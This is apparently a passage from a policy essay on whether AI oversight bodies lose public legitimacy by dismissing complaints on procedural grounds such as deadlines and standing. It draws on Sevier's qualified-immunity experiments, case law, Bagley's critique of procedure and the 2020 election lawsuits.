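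MacCoun suggests a way to tell the cases apart without first deciding what people deserve, which is to compare what a procedure leads them to believe with what it actually does. Suppose a complainant leaves a three-day hearing thinking that the tribunal weighed the evidence about untested models, when it could rule only on the date on the form. The complainant's good opinion of the tribunal then rests on a mistake. If the tribunal said at the outset that it would listen but could rule only on the date, whatever respect it earns is deserved. Any remedy that relies on voice, including those open to AI oversight bodies, therefore must not mislead people about what their voice can affect. This also makes the Swedish findings look less gloomy, because if losers are hard to persuade that anyone listened, they are also hard to fool.

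### What survives of the premise

There is good evidence that people value being heard, even when it cannot help them win. The evidence comes from laboratory experiments, surveys of people with real disputes, and New Jersey litigants who chose a hearing when they could have settled.

People decide whether to accept a particular decision mostly by whether they like it, and which reasonable procedure is used makes little difference. Procedure probably has more influence on what they think of the institution, but the best evidence for this concerns how fair a procedure felt, and losing makes a procedure feel less fair. An authority that visibly listens can expect to recover some of the support it loses by disappointing people. The only good estimate is about a third, and it comes from a scenario that simply told people that the politicians had followed the debate. In Suburbia, where people had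 to judge this for themselves, about half of the parents were dissatisfied, and they were much less ready to believe that anyone had listened.

The weakest part of the second premise is the claim that people who lose need an answer from the authority as well as a hearing, mainly because researchers have rarely studied the two separately. Litigants in New Jersey wanted a verdict on the merits, but they received it together with a hearing. Telling people that politicians had explained themselves added almost nothing to telling them that the politicians had listened, and showing 1,243 respondents the actual arguments did no better. Except in a few experiments by Justin Sevier on rulings that never reach the merits, almost everyone studied received a decision on the substance and then said how they felt about it. The defensible version of the premise is therefore that people who lose think better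 of an authority if they believe it heard them. It is still unclear whether they also need an answer, and the case against settling disputes on procedural grounds depends on that claim.

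## Experiments on rulings that never reach the merits

The third premise is that an institution loses more respect from a procedural ending than from a loss on the merits. Of the studies on how people accept decisions, Sevier's *Qualified Illegitimacy* (2023) came closest to testing this. In four experiments, Americans read about lawsuits against police officers and rated the legitimacy of the court or its procedure. Some of the lawsuits ended without any court deciding whether the officers had done wrong.

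### A defence that can skip the question

An 1871 law lets Americans sue state officials who violate their constitutional rights. The Supreme Court later created a defence called qualified immunity, which ends the suit if the law was not "clearly established" when the official acted. The plaintiff usually has to find an earlier case that settled the point beyond debate. According to The Volokh Conspiracy, the Court usually justifies this defence by saying that officials who fear being sued may not do their jobs with enough zeal.

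A court can grant an official immunity without deciding whether the official violated the Constitution. From 2001 to 2009 the Supreme Court required judges to decide the constitutional question first, and since then they have been free to skip it. The law professors Aaron Nielson and Christopher Walker found that appeals courts still decided it nearly two-thirds of the time.

Sevier based the main story on a real case. In 2014 police in Idaho were looking for Shaniz West's ex-boyfriend. West gave them her key and left, but instead of using it, a SWAT team fired tear gas through her windows. After a ten-hour standoff they found only her dog. The damage came to about $20,000. A federal appeals court held the officers immune because no clearly established law covered the way they had entered, without deciding whether the entry was constitutional. In 2020 the Supreme Court refused to hear the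 case.

### Losing with an answer and losing without one

In the first experiment, Study 1a, Sevier recruited 502 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each read a made-up newspaper report of West's case, with the same facts but one of three endings, and rated the court's legitimacy from 1 to 7. The average rating was 5.94 when a jury found for West and 4.98 when a jury found that the officers had behaved reasonably. It was 3.69, below the midpoint of the scale, when the judge ended the case before trial because the officers were immune.

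The court lost 0.96 points when West lost at trial, and a further 1.29 when she lost without a trial or a ruling on the merits. The second drop is more than half of the 2.25-point total. This looks like the reverse of the Swedish experiments, where the outcome mattered about eight times as much as the procedure.

The two results are closer than they look. The Swedish figure measures the effect of getting the decision one personally wanted, whereas the 0.96 is an average over readers who disagreed about who should win. In a later study of the same case, 66% thought West should have won. If 66% of the Study 1a readers sided with her, 34% sided with the officers, and both groups cared equally, their reactions would partly cancel, and the average would shift by only 0.32 times the effect on each reader (0.66 minus 0.34). A shift of 0.96 would then imply that getting the preferred result is worth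 about 3 points out of a possible 6. This calculation is rough, but it gives no reason to think that Americans cared less than Swedes about outcomes. Sevier also compared a full jury trial with no trial at all, a much bigger contrast than the one between a referendum and a council vote.

The 1.29 figure combines the effects of having no trial and getting no ruling on the merits. Study 1b separates them by adding summary judgment, in which a judge rules on the merits without a trial because no reasonable jury could find for the other side. Participants read that either the plaintiff or the defendants had won, at trial or on summary judgment, or that the defendants had won on immunity. Half read about West, and the others read about a California case in which the plaintiffs accused police of stealing cash and rare coins during a search. The choice of case made no measurable difference, so Sevier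 combined the results.

Legitimacy ratings again fell steadily, from the highest when the plaintiff won at trial to the lowest when the court granted immunity. A court that granted immunity scored 0.90 points lower than one that gave the defendants summary judgment. The standard error was 0.31, so the true gap is plausibly between 0.3 and 1.5 points.

This is the best available evidence for the third premise. In both versions, the plaintiff lost without a trial after the judge held oral argument. Readers thought better of the court that granted summary judgment than of the one that left her complaint undecided, even though a ruling that no reasonable jury could side with her might have seemed harsher.

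### How much of the gap to believe

Sevier also asked readers how well the court had heard each side and how fair the procedure was, then used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of the gap in perceived legitimacy those opinions explained. They accounted for 0.78 of the model's total gap of 0.95, and the remaining 0.17 was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The largest single path accounted for 0.46 and led from believing that the court had not heard the plaintiff, to believing that the procedure was unfair, to seeing the court as less legitimate.

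Such an analysis cannot show that these opinions caused the drop, because Sevier randomly assigned the endings but not the opinions. As in the Dutch court study, readers who disliked the ruling could also have given everything lower ratings. This may have happened, since immunity lowered readers' sense that the court had heard the defendants (by 0.63 standard deviations) more than their sense that it had heard the plaintiff (by 0.44), although the defendants had asked for this ruling and got it.

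Both reports described oral argument, yet readers thought the plaintiff was heard less when the court gave no answer on the merits. Perhaps people say that a court "heard" a party when they mean that it dealt with the dispute. If so, the evidence that people value a hearing would partly be evidence that they value an answer. The data fit both this reading and the previous one.

A bigger problem is that Sevier dropped many participants from Study 1b after they had read the report, which can undo the random assignment. Sevier recruited 505 people and analysed 348. Five failed an attention check, and 152 failed at least one question about what they had read, most often whether the court had declared the defendants immune. Sevier expected this, since even lawyers might confuse the two kinds of ruling, and recruited extra people to allow for it. But if the immunity report confused more readers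 than the others did, the people left in that group may have been unusually careful or unusually interested in law.

The exclusions also affect how well the result applies to the public. Most newspaper readers will not take a comprehension test, and people who do not notice that a question went unanswered are unlikely to hold it against the court. If the excluded participants reacted the same way to both rulings, the gap across everyone recruited would be about 0.6 instead of 0.9 (0.90 × 348/505). Each group also had only about 70 people. A study of that size can reliably detect only gaps of around 0.85 or more, and the significant gaps it finds tend to be overestimates.

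### Being answered and being told you were right

Regulators could dismiss a complaint and still answer the question it raised. Study 2 tests something similar. Sevier gave 302 people a report of West's case on appeal, in which the officers always won because they were immune. In half of the reports, the appeals court overturned a jury's award to West, and in the other half it upheld a lower court's grant of immunity. The court also either ruled that the officers had acted unconstitutionally or declined to decide whether they had.

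| What the appeals court did | Also ruled the conduct unconstitutional | Declined to rule on the conduct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overturned a jury award to West | 5.18 | 4.20 | 0.98 |
| Confirmed the grant of immunity | 4.84 | 4.84 | 0.00 |

The answer added almost a full point when the court took an award away and nothing when it left things as they were. Sevier suggests that people feel losses more strongly than gains, and that an answer therefore consoles them when a court takes back a victory.

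The second row matters more for AI oversight, because a regulator that rejects a complaint at the outset, and a tribunal that upholds the rejection, take no award from anyone. In the version closest to that situation, readers gave the court no credit for answering. With about 72 people in each group, the study could have missed a gap of up to about 0.6 in either direction, so this is weak evidence that answers don't help. But the study does not support the idea that adding an answer to an ordinary dismissal restores legitimacy.

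Even the gain of 0.98 may not come from getting an answer. Every reader who got one read that the officers had violated the constitution, so West lost but the court said she had been right. Readers who sympathised with her may have responded more favourably because the court took her side. Sevier admits in a footnote that some participants may not have understood that the ruling left the result unchanged, and proposes a version in which the court says the officers had not violated the constitution.

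Nielson and Walker found that when appeals courts granted immunity and also ruled on the conduct, 92% of the rulings said there had been no violation. Study 2 tested the opposite answer, which plaintiffs get in about one such case in twelve. Study 1b gives some evidence about merits rulings against the plaintiff, but its summary judgment replaced the procedural ruling instead of accompanying it. Neither study shows how people react when a court dismisses a complaint on procedure and adds that it would have failed anyway.

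Reactions in Study 2 were mild. Across all four versions, 71% of participants called the decision legitimate, although 66% thought West should have won. If everyone answered both questions, at least 37% (71 plus 66, minus 100) held both views, which is more than half of those who disagreed with the result. The disagreement over immunity somewhat reduced respect for the court, but most people were still willing to accept its decision.

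The absolute scores are less reliable than the gaps within each study. Immunity without an answer scored 3.69 in Study 1a and 4.84 in Study 2, where the appeals court confirmed it, a difference larger than most of the effects in either study. The questions were not identical, and a second court may have reassured some readers, but the comparison between the studies was not randomised, so it cannot show that it did.

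### What people prefer when they can compare

In Study 3, Sevier showed 195 people short descriptions of five ways to handle lawsuits against officials, with the drawbacks and benefits of each. Participants ranked the procedures and then rated each one's legitimacy from 1 to 7.

| Procedure | Legitimacy rating |
|---|---|
| Officials can argue that they acted reasonably, but only as a defence at a jury trial | 5.89 |
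| Officials are liable for any violation, whatever they believed | 4.10 |
| The court must first rule on the conduct, and can then grant immunity (the 2001–2009 rule) | 3.83 |
| Officials escape liability if they acted in good faith | 3.08 |
| The court can grant immunity without ruling on the conduct (the current rule) | 2.98 |

The rankings formed the same three tiers, with the trial alone at the top and good faith and the current rule at the bottom. The 2001–2009 rule and the current one make the most useful comparison, since they differ mainly in whether the court has to answer. The rule that requires an answer scored 0.85 higher, about the same gap as in Study 1b.

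The agreement is encouraging, but the studies measure different things. People who see the options side by side will almost certainly notice that one of them leaves the question open, while someone reading about a dismissal in the news sees only one outcome and may never think of the alternative. Participants also said that a ruling on the constitutional question mattered more to them (5.66) than a trial did (4.84), yet they rated the trial procedure far above the two that require a ruling. A trial offers both a hearing and a verdict, as arbitration did in New Jersey, and the ratings don't show which of these people valued.

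### From immunity to deadlines

Even if the immunity results are right, they may not apply to complaints filed too late. Immunity is available only to officials, and many Americans object to it on principle. In a July 2020 poll by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, and the polling firm YouGov, 69% of those who had heard of the doctrine wanted to abolish it for police, as did 58% of those who first learned of it from the survey. Large majorities said that police should answer for constitutional violations even if they had not known they were breaking the law. Courts probably lost some legitimacy in these experiments because people think the rule favours the police.

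A deadline applies to everyone, and the complainant could have met it. Readers may well blame someone who waited three years to complain, whereas Shaniz West did nothing to bring immunity on herself. On the other hand, a grant of immunity involves a finding that the law was too unclear for the officers to know better, while a dismissal for lateness involves no judgment about the conduct. My best guess is that a time bar reduces trust in a court less than immunity does, but the experiments described here do not test time bars, dismissals for lack of standing, or a regulator's refusal to investigate.

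The kind of dispute may also matter. Sevier (2019), in *A [Relational] Theory of Procedure*, reports three earlier experiments in which people thought a ruling more legitimate when the procedure suited the conflict. They preferred an adversarial contest for disputes about the relationship between the parties, and an inquiry led by the decision-maker for other disputes. A householder's quarrel with the police looks like the first kind. Whether a company ran the safety tests it promised is mostly a question of fact, and people might be content for an inspector to settle it without a trial, though they would still need the inspector to report an answer.

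The four immunity experiments do not seem to have been replicated, so the nearest checks come from research on the US Supreme Court. *Procedural Justice and the Shadow Docket* (Davis and Benesh, 2023) reports a 2022 experiment with 3,793 people that was preregistered, meaning its design was fixed in public beforehand. Participants read about an immigration or death-penalty case that the Court had decided in one of two ways. In the usual process, the justices heard argument, deliberated for months and published a long signed opinion. In the emergency process, which critics call the shadow docket, they issued an unsigned paragraph within days.

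Of those who read about the usual process, 77% said the Court had decided fairly, compared with 70% of those who read about the emergency order. Approval of the Court fell mainly among people who disliked the result, and lasting support hardly changed. Davis and Benesh kept the participants who failed their attention checks, fewer than one in ten, because dropping them could have biased the comparison. They ran the survey just as a draft of the Court's abortion ruling leaked and in the weeks after, when that much bigger story was competing for people's attention. Smart's *A Shadow's Influence?* reports another survey experiment in which emergency procedure reduced support for the Court.

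In the emergency version of Davis and Benesh's immigration scenario, the Court still decided the legal question and gave a short reason. Their experiment therefore measures the effect of an abbreviated process and provides little evidence about what happens when the legal question goes unanswered. It bears on the third premise mainly through the size of its effects. A brief, late-night order lowered the Court's perceived fairness by seven percentage points but barely changed diffuse support, so a drop on a seven-point scale minutes after reading a story may have little lasting effect.

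In December 2020 the Supreme Court dismissed, for lack of standing, a suit by Texas that sought to cancel four other states' electoral votes. Donald Trump complained that his side was "never even given our day in Court!" Bartels and Kramon (2025), in *Can the Supreme Court Generate Public Acceptance of Election Rulings?*, surveyed about a thousand Americans each time at several points around the election. Shortly after the networks called the election for Joe Biden, 48% of Democrats agreed that Biden should accept a Supreme Court ruling on the election even if he lost. After the dismissal, 73% agreed. Among Republicans asked the same about Trump, agreement fell from 86% just before the election to 76% after the dismissal.

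After the procedural ending, Democrats' willingness to accept the Court's rulings rose by more than Republicans' fell. The obvious explanation is that Democrats had feared the Court would help Trump, and it did not. However, no comparison group read about a ruling on the merits, the wording of the question changed between surveys, and the Electoral College had voted in the meantime. About a third of strong Republicans still did not think Trump should accept the Court's decisions, and it is impossible to say how many of them a ruling on the fraud claims would have persuaded.

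### An experiment on AI disputes

An experiment could settle much of this for AI oversight. Participants would read a news report of a complaint like the schoolteacher's, alleging that a developer released a model without the outside tests it had promised. In every version, an oversight body holds the same two-day hearing and the complaint fails, and only the announcement differs.

| What the body announces | What the comparison would show |
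|---|---|
| The company kept its promise | The baseline: an ordinary loss on the merits |
| The complaint came too late | Against the baseline, whether a procedural ending costs more respect than losing |
| The complaint came too late, and the company kept its promise anyway | Against a bare "too late", whether people value an unwelcome answer |
| The complaint came too late, but the company broke its promise | Against the previous version, how much of the benefit comes from vindication |
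| The complaint came too late, with the reason for the deadline and the name of a body that can still act | Whether a cheaper remedy works as well as an answer |

One more group would read that the complainant lacked standing, and another that the body had declined to investigate. The refusal to investigate would have to come without a hearing, as in practice, so it would need its own comparison group.

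The groups must be much larger than those in Sevier's studies, where ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.8 points. An 80% chance of detecting a 0.3-point gap, a third of the gap in Study 1b, would require about 560 people per group (2 × 2.8² × (1.8/0.3)²). Eight groups would require about 4,500 people, somewhat more than Davis and Benesh recruited. Researchers should recruit a nationally representative sample and preregister the comparisons.

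Researchers should ask every participant whether the body decided that the company kept its promise, and treat the answers as a result, not as grounds for excluding people who misunderstood the story. The answers would test the first premise. Researchers should also ask participants beforehand how much they trust AI companies, since that will largely decide which outcome they want. Asking afterwards whom they blame would test the fourth premise, and a second interview two months later would show whether any loss of respect lasted.

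Reading one news story cannot reproduce the effect of reading about the tenth dismissal in a row. An experiment that found no difference in trust between procedural dismissals and rulings on the merits would therefore not show that a body can keep public trust without ever ruling on the merits. A finding that such rulings raise trust only when the complainant wins would be more awkward. An honest body will sometimes conclude that the developer kept its word, and in that case publishing every ruling would earn it less goodwill than publishing only the popular ones.

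## What procedural limits are for, and when they protect legitimacy

In Sevier's experiments, readers thought less of a court that closed a case without ruling on the officers' conduct. But most of the rules that lead to such outcomes protect somebody, and an institution could lose more respect by ignoring them than by following them. Deadlines, standing, jurisdiction and duties to consult protect different things, so a good defence of one may not apply to another.

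### Deadlines

In *Peixeiro v. Haberman*, which Alexi's *Statutes of Limitation* quotes, Justice Major of the Supreme Court of Canada gave the three usual reasons for limitation periods. First, after enough time, people should be able to stop worrying about being held to "ancient obligations". Second, courts should not have to rely on stale evidence, and potential defendants should not have to keep records for ever. Third, people with a claim should pursue it promptly.

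These reasons apply readily to AI. If the schoolteacher waits four years to complain that a developer released a model without outside tests, the developer may have retired the model and deleted the test logs. A tribunal that ruled anyway could easily be wrong, and a wrong ruling about safety may do more harm than no ruling.

The third reason is weaker when people cannot know that they have a complaint. For some private victims of fraud, American courts start the time limit only when the victim could have discovered the fraud. The law firm Weil (2013) explains that this is meant to preserve the claims of people who do not know they have been harmed. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US financial markets, asked for the same treatment in *Gabelli v. SEC*, and the Supreme Court unanimously refused in 2013. Gibson Dunn (2013) quotes the Court's reasoning that an ordinary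 victim has no cause to suspect fraud, whereas the SEC's "very purpose is to root it out", and it can subpoena documents and pay whistleblowers. Members of the public can rarely tell from outside that an AI developer skipped a test, so the time limit on their complaints should start late, but a regulator with inspection powers has less excuse for not finding out.

Courts sometimes enforce deadlines against powerful parties, too. In 2019 Michigan's attorney general sued the energy company Enbridge to stop it running an oil pipeline under the Straits of Mackinac, citing the risk of a spill. Enbridge had 30 days to move the case from state to federal court but took 887. In April 2026 the US Supreme Court unanimously sent the case back to state court. In the opinion, published on FindLaw, Justice Sotomayor wrote that Congress wanted courts to settle such threshold questions "early and conclusively",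 and that late moves would waste the work already done. A strict deadline also helps a court's reputation, because a judge with no power to excuse lateness cannot excuse it as a favor to friends. Even so, the courts took more than four years after Enbridge's late move to decide which of them should hear the case.

Some deadlines serve none of Major's purposes. Pierre Riley, whom the US government wanted to deport to Jamaica, said that a drug kingpin there would have him killed. An immigration judge believed him, but an appeals board overruled the judge, and Riley went to court three days later. In *Riley v. Bondi* (2025), a majority of the Supreme Court held that his 30 days had started with the original deportation order, 16 months before the board's decision. Sotomayor, dissenting on this point, wrote that "One should not be required to appeal an order before it exists." Riley could not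 have met that deadline, however diligent he was. His case survived only because all nine justices agreed that the deadline was not "jurisdictional", and the government had chosen not to enforce it.

### Why some courts may not answer

The defence of standing rules and limits on jurisdiction (a body's legal power to decide) starts from the fact that judges are not elected to make policy. If anyone who disliked a regulator's decision could challenge it in court, judges would end up supervising the regulator on questions that voters gave to somebody else. The Supreme Court has written of the "proper—and properly limited—role of the courts in a democratic society".

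The US Constitution gives federal courts power over "Cases" and "Controversies", which they have long read as barring them from issuing advisory opinions. When President George Washington asked the Supreme Court justices for their opinion on a treaty in 1793, they declined, citing the separation of powers, according to EBSCO's *Advisory opinions and the Supreme Court*.

*Steel Co. v. Citizens for a Better Environment* (1998) shows how far procedural limits can go. Federal law required a Chicago manufacturer to file yearly reports on the hazardous chemicals it used. According to Past Paper Hero's *Steel Co. v. Citizens for a Better Env't*, a summary for law students, an environmental group alleged that the company had for years filed its reports late or not at all. The company then filed everything it owed. The group still sought penalties, but these would have gone to the US Treasury, and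 the Supreme Court held that the group had no standing because nothing it asked for would repair its own injury. An AI developer that reported accidents late and then caught up might defeat a lawsuit in the same way.

*Jurisdictional Avoidance* (Kulp, 2021) describes a practice called hypothetical jurisdiction, which some lower courts used before 1998. If the merits were easier to decide than the court's own power, and the same side would win either way, the court assumed that it had the power and ruled on the merits. Justice Scalia rejected this in *Steel Co.*, explaining that a court without jurisdiction can only say so and dismiss the case. He wrote that a court exceeds its powers if it goes on to say what a law means, and that a hypothetical judgment "comes to the same thing as an advisory opinion".

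The best reason for an institution to leave a question unanswered is that it has no authority to answer it. A court that publicly declared that a company had broken the law, without authority to judge the company, would be exercising power that nobody gave it. It might gain perceived legitimacy, since people like answers, but it would lose normative legitimacy. So a federal court without jurisdiction cannot make a dismissal easier to accept by publishing a non-binding merits statement, which answers the substantive question without changing who wins.

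In practice, courts have been less strict. Stillman (2016) reports in *Hypothetical Statutory Jurisdiction and the Limits of Federal Judicial Power* that most lower courts read *Steel Co.* narrowly to keep their flexibility, and Steinman notes in *After Steel Co* that several justices distanced themselves from Scalia's ban. Kulp's main complaint is about a 2002 ruling by Sotomayor, then an appeals judge, that let a court go straight to the merits if it had already rejected the same challenge to the same government policy. This exception is of little use to the public because it applies only where the answer is already known.

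Most deadlines restrict the parties and not the court's power, unless Congress has clearly made them jurisdictional. The defendant can choose not to raise such a deadline, as the government did in Riley's case. A court that finds a claim late can also lawfully add that the claim would have failed anyway, so a federal court that rules only on lateness has usually chosen not to address the merits. Courts still may not ignore these deadlines. Since *Riley*, the Sixth Circuit, which covers Michigan, has allowed exceptions to the 30-day limit, though the State Bar of Michigan reports that it refused one to an asylum seeker partly because he had known about the filing requirement. The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, treats the same limit as mandatory.

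Agencies and standards bodies have more freedom than federal courts, because the constitutional limit on those courts does not apply to them. An agency gets its powers from a statute, and a standards body, usually a private association, gets them largely from its own rules. Whoever writes the statute or rules can allow the body to hear late complaints or publish its view of them. The appeals board that ruled against Riley, which is part of the executive branch, now excuses some late appeals on the same standard as the courts, according to the American Immigration Lawyers Association's *Riley v. Bondi*. A regulator with inspection powers may be able to investigate without a valid complaint. So when an AI office says it cannot comment on a complaint because it arrived late, it is probably describing a rule that it or the legislature could change.

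### Silence as a strategy

In his 1961 essay *The Passive Virtues*, the Yale law professor Alexander Bickel argued that a court may be wise not to answer a question even when it has the power to. Sunstein's *The Supreme Court's Current Dilemma* applies this argument to the present. Bickel thought that the Supreme Court did, and should, use doctrines such as standing and ripeness (whether a dispute has developed far enough to decide) to avoid ruling on some fundamental questions, so that it neither struck a law down nor approved it. "No good society can be unprincipled; and no viable society can be principle-ridden," he wrote. His model was Abraham Lincoln, who believed that slavery was deeply wrong but also thought that acting against it too soon, in the face of strong public opposition, might fail.

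In the 1950s, the US Supreme Court avoided ruling on state bans on interracial marriage. The principle was clear enough, but the country was fighting over school desegregation, and the justices did not want to make that fight worse. By declining to rule, a court avoids mistakes and saves its authority for a confrontation it can win. Sunstein thinks this argument is unusually strong now, when a president might defy a court order with the support of much of the country.

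An AI oversight body has some reason to settle disputes on procedural grounds. It has little diffuse support to fall back on, and because the science of testing AI systems is unsettled, a confident ruling on whether a model was safe enough might look foolish a year later.

Bickel has had many critics. Two years before the essay, Wechsler (1959) had argued in *Toward Neutral Principles of Constitutional Law* that courts have a duty to decide every constitutional case that meets the jurisdictional and procedural requirements. Seidman points out in *Too principled to stand on principle?* that a court can also gain power through a show of modesty, as Chief Justice John Marshall did in *Marbury v. Madison* in 1803.

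Two further problems with avoiding a ruling matter more for AI oversight. First, waiting works only if the question will come back. The bans on interracial marriage stayed in force, so other couples could challenge them, and the Supreme Court struck them down in 1967, though the delay harmed couples who wanted to marry in the meantime. But whether a developer tested a particular model last March is a question of fact that gets harder to answer every year. Second, the strategy works only if the court doesn't admit to it. A court that wrote "we are dismissing this case because we fear the reaction" would lose the respect it was trying to keep, so it has to give standing or ripeness as its reason. An AI office that cannot yet judge a model can be more honest by saying so and naming the evidence it would need.

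### Bagley's case against procedure

The remaining kind of limit is a duty to consult. Before a US agency makes a binding rule, it usually has to publish a draft and consider public comments. People get a say before the rule binds them, and the agency can learn things it did not know. If the agency skips part of this process, a court can strike down the rule. The FTC lost its rule on cancelling subscriptions this way, because it left out a required analysis.

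In *The Procedure Fetish*, Bagley (2019) argues that lawyers' common claim that such procedures earn an agency its legitimacy is largely a myth. People respect an agency that seems "capable, informed, prompt, responsive, and fair", and mandatory procedure can work against several of these qualities. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, sets interest rates without asking for public comments, yet in a 2018 poll 63% of Americans viewed it favourably and 19% unfavourably. The US tax authority long ignored many of the rules that other agencies follow, and Americans kept paying their taxes.

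These examples show that an agency can be respected without much formal procedure. Procedure might still add to that respect, since nobody knows how popular the Fed would be if it took comments, and people may like it for its results. Bagley also concedes that formal procedure may matter to individuals whose own rights are at stake. For rules that bind everyone, though, Bagley's view fits the Swedish finding that the choice between respectable procedures hardly affects whether people accept a decision.

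Procedure also costs money, which gives wealthier parties an advantage. Financial institutions and their representatives accounted for 93% of the contacts with federal agencies before those agencies proposed the Volcker Rule, which restricts banks' trading. At the Environmental Protection Agency, industry groups had 170 times as many early contacts as public interest groups. Bagley counted 106 reported challenges to agency rules in two Washington courts in 2015 and 2016. Regulated businesses or their trade associations brought 66 of them, and public interest groups took part in 30.

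The Clean Water Rule is Bagley's main example of what this can lead to. To clarify which wetlands federal law protects, two agencies reviewed 1,200 scientific studies and answered more than a million comments. Many of the comments asked for a clear rule based on distance from the water, and the agencies adopted one. Several states then sued on the ground that the draft had not given fair notice of it, though many of them had asked for such limits themselves, and an appeals court blocked the rule across the country. The next administration suspended the rule, and another court struck down the suspension because the agencies had not put it through notice and comment. By then, about half the states were under the new rule and half under older ones of doubtful legality. Seventeen years had passed since the Supreme Court first found the old rules defective, and no court in these cases had settled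 which wetlands the law protects.

Bagley's argument supports both sides when applied to AI oversight. It strengthens the worry about settling disputes on procedural grounds, because well-funded developers will be best at finding the missed step that invalidates a safety rule. The public has fewer such options because, as Bagley observes, courts almost never meaningfully review an agency's failure to act, which is often what people worried about AI will want to challenge.

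But Bagley's argument also counts against the proposed cure. Deadlines and standing rules limit lawsuits against regulators as well as complaints to them, so they can protect a regulator's testing rule when a developer sues too late. A duty to answer every complaint would also be a new procedure. The US Freedom of Information Act, which requires agencies to respond to anyone who asks for records, shows the risk. Businesses became its heaviest users, often to learn about competitors, and their requests probably slow down the answers that journalists get. Developers could use a duty to answer complaints in the same way, by complaining about each other until the staff had no time for anyone else. Bagley objects to procedures that the law imposes, not to those that agencies choose for themselves, so an AI overseer would do better with the power to answer a failed complaint than with a duty to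 answer all of them.

### A missing consultation and a complaint one day late

Suppose that a regulator orders developers to let outsiders test powerful models before release, but never asks for public comment. A developer sues, and a court strikes down the rule for that reason. Suppose also that a schoolteacher has 30 days to complain about an untested release, and the regulator rejects the complaint because it arrives on day 31. Neither decision addresses the merits. The question is whether people should trust the institutions less afterwards, not whether they will.

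When a court strikes down a rule because the regulator failed to consult, the public should probably trust the regulator less, since it denied people a say, but has no reason to trust the court less. The duty to consult exists so that people can speak before a rule binds them, and striking down the rule gives them that chance when the regulator starts again. The public goes without the rule in the meantime, though a court can sometimes avoid this by leaving the rule in force while the regulator consults. Bagley argues that judges are too quick to throw out defective rules.

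The late complaint is harder to judge, because one extra day destroys no evidence and hardly disturbs the developer's peace of mind. The best argument for rejecting it is that there has to be a cutoff, and a regulator that forgives one day will next have to decide about two. That is a good reason not to fine the developer, which can then rely on the date, but a poor reason not to find out whether the tests took place, since the model may still be in use. Deadlines also penalise people who delay in asserting their rights, but most of the people at risk from an untested model did not know there was a complaint to make. If the regulator can investigate the tests on its own initiative but drops the matter because of the date, people are right to trust it less. They have no such reason if it tells the teacher that the complaint is too late for a fine but that an inspector will check the tests.

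This suggests that ending a dispute on procedural grounds protects legitimacy if the purpose of the procedural limit requires the body to stop where it does, and is evasive if the body could lawfully have gone on but stops sooner than that purpose requires.

The dismissal in *Steel Co.* was protective, because the Court had no power to say more. Rejecting the schoolteacher's complaint after four years could be protective too, if the logs were gone and any finding would be a guess. In the Clean Water dispute, by Bagley's account, the suspension had skipped notice and comment, so striking it down protected people who had not been heard. Blocking the original rule did much less for anyone's chance to speak, because it had already received a million comments. The Court's silence on interracial marriage was evasive. Bickel might accept that description and reply that the silence was worth it,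 and perhaps it was, but people who learned the real reason would have been entitled to hold it against the Court.

The criterion has weaknesses. People can disagree about what a limit is for, and the body that wants to stop will usually be the one deciding. One check is whether the regulator would also turn away a developer that challenged a fine one day late. No experiment has tested whether the public draws this distinction, and many people may resent both kinds of ending equally. Regulators also cannot investigate everything they lawfully could. An inspector who spends a month on the teacher's complaint has less time for others that may be more serious. A regulator that drops the complaint for that reason is setting priorities, as it must, but it is being evasive if it tells the teacher that the date was the reason.

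## Courts and regulators that closed disputes without an answer

The fourth premise is that the loss of respect lasts and spreads to people who had no part in the dispute. Experiments are a poor test of this because participants read one article and answer questions a few minutes later. Real disputes run for years in front of a large audience, so they should be more informative. This section covers the lawsuits over the 2020 US presidential election, a pair of climate cases, the licensing hearings for American nuclear plants, and a suit, dismissed in 2026, against an agency that had stopped investigating certain complaints.

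Case studies, however detailed, have no comparison group. Nobody can rerun the 2020 litigation with a ruling on the merits every time and count how many people would still have doubted the result. Losers also have a motive to blame procedure. "The judge refused to look at my evidence" is easier to tell supporters than "the judge looked and was not persuaded", so angry statements after a dismissal are weak evidence of what caused the anger. The endings people write about are also the ones that caused controversy, which makes procedural endings in general look more damaging than they probably are.

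### The 2020 election suits

Donald Trump and his supporters filed 64 cases in the six states that decided the 2020 election. Eight conservatives, including former Republican senators and retired federal judges, reviewed all of them in *Lost, Not Stolen* (Danforth, Ginsberg and colleagues, 2022). By their count, judges dismissed 20 cases before a hearing on the merits, the plaintiffs withdrew 14, and the other 30 included a hearing on the merits. Trump's side won one case, in Pennsylvania, which involved far too few votes to change the result.

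Most of the cases (34 of 64) never got a hearing on the merits, but Trump's side dropped 14 of those. Of the 50 cases that the plaintiffs did not drop, 60% got a merits hearing.

Trump's complaint that no court had judged the 2020 election on its merits lasted nearly four years, and people with no connection to the lawsuits took it up. The day after the Supreme Court dismissed Texas's suit for lack of standing, he tweeted, "We've not gotten any court to judge this (the vote) on its ...". Nearly two years later, an Instagram post said of the courts, "They dismissed the cases, not the evidence". *Courts did review Trump campaign ‘evidence’ of election fraud* (Czopek, 2022), published by the fact-checking site PolitiFact, rated that claim false. In a presidential debate in September 2024, Trump still said his side had lost on standing, which he called "A technicality". *Trump Had 2020 Court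 Challenges Rejected ‘On the Merits’* (Bernstein, 2024) rebutted him two days later.

Some courts did rule on the evidence in lawsuits over the 2020 election. A Nevada judge who said he had considered all the evidence ruled that Trump's supporters had not proved fraud "under any standard of proof". In Pennsylvania, Judge Stephanos Bibas, whom Trump had appointed, wrote for a federal appeals court that "calling an election unfair does not make it so". Bibas also noted that the campaign had never alleged fraud in that case. Danforth and colleagues found that Trump called the Pennsylvania election fraudulent in public but his lawyers never made the charge in court there, so judges had no fraud claim to decide.

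The Campaign Legal Center's *Results of Lawsuits Regarding the 2020 Elections* lists ten cases that courts decided at least partly on the merits. In four of them, a federal judge found that the plaintiffs lacked standing, or could have dismissed the suit on that ground, but discussed their claims anyway. The Arizona judge largely dismissed a suit for lack of standing but added that its fraud allegations relied on anonymous witnesses and hearsay, and that one expert had used a study of unknown authorship. A federal judge who finds no standing is supposed to say so and stop, as Justice Scalia insisted in *Steel Co.* These judges may have thought that claims about an election needed an answer.

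In Georgia, a judge rejected a Trump supporter's suit on three separate grounds: lack of standing, too much delay, and lack of merit. Bernstein points out that the appeals court then upheld the ruling on standing alone. The final ruling was therefore purely procedural, although the trial judge's ruling on the merits is still public.

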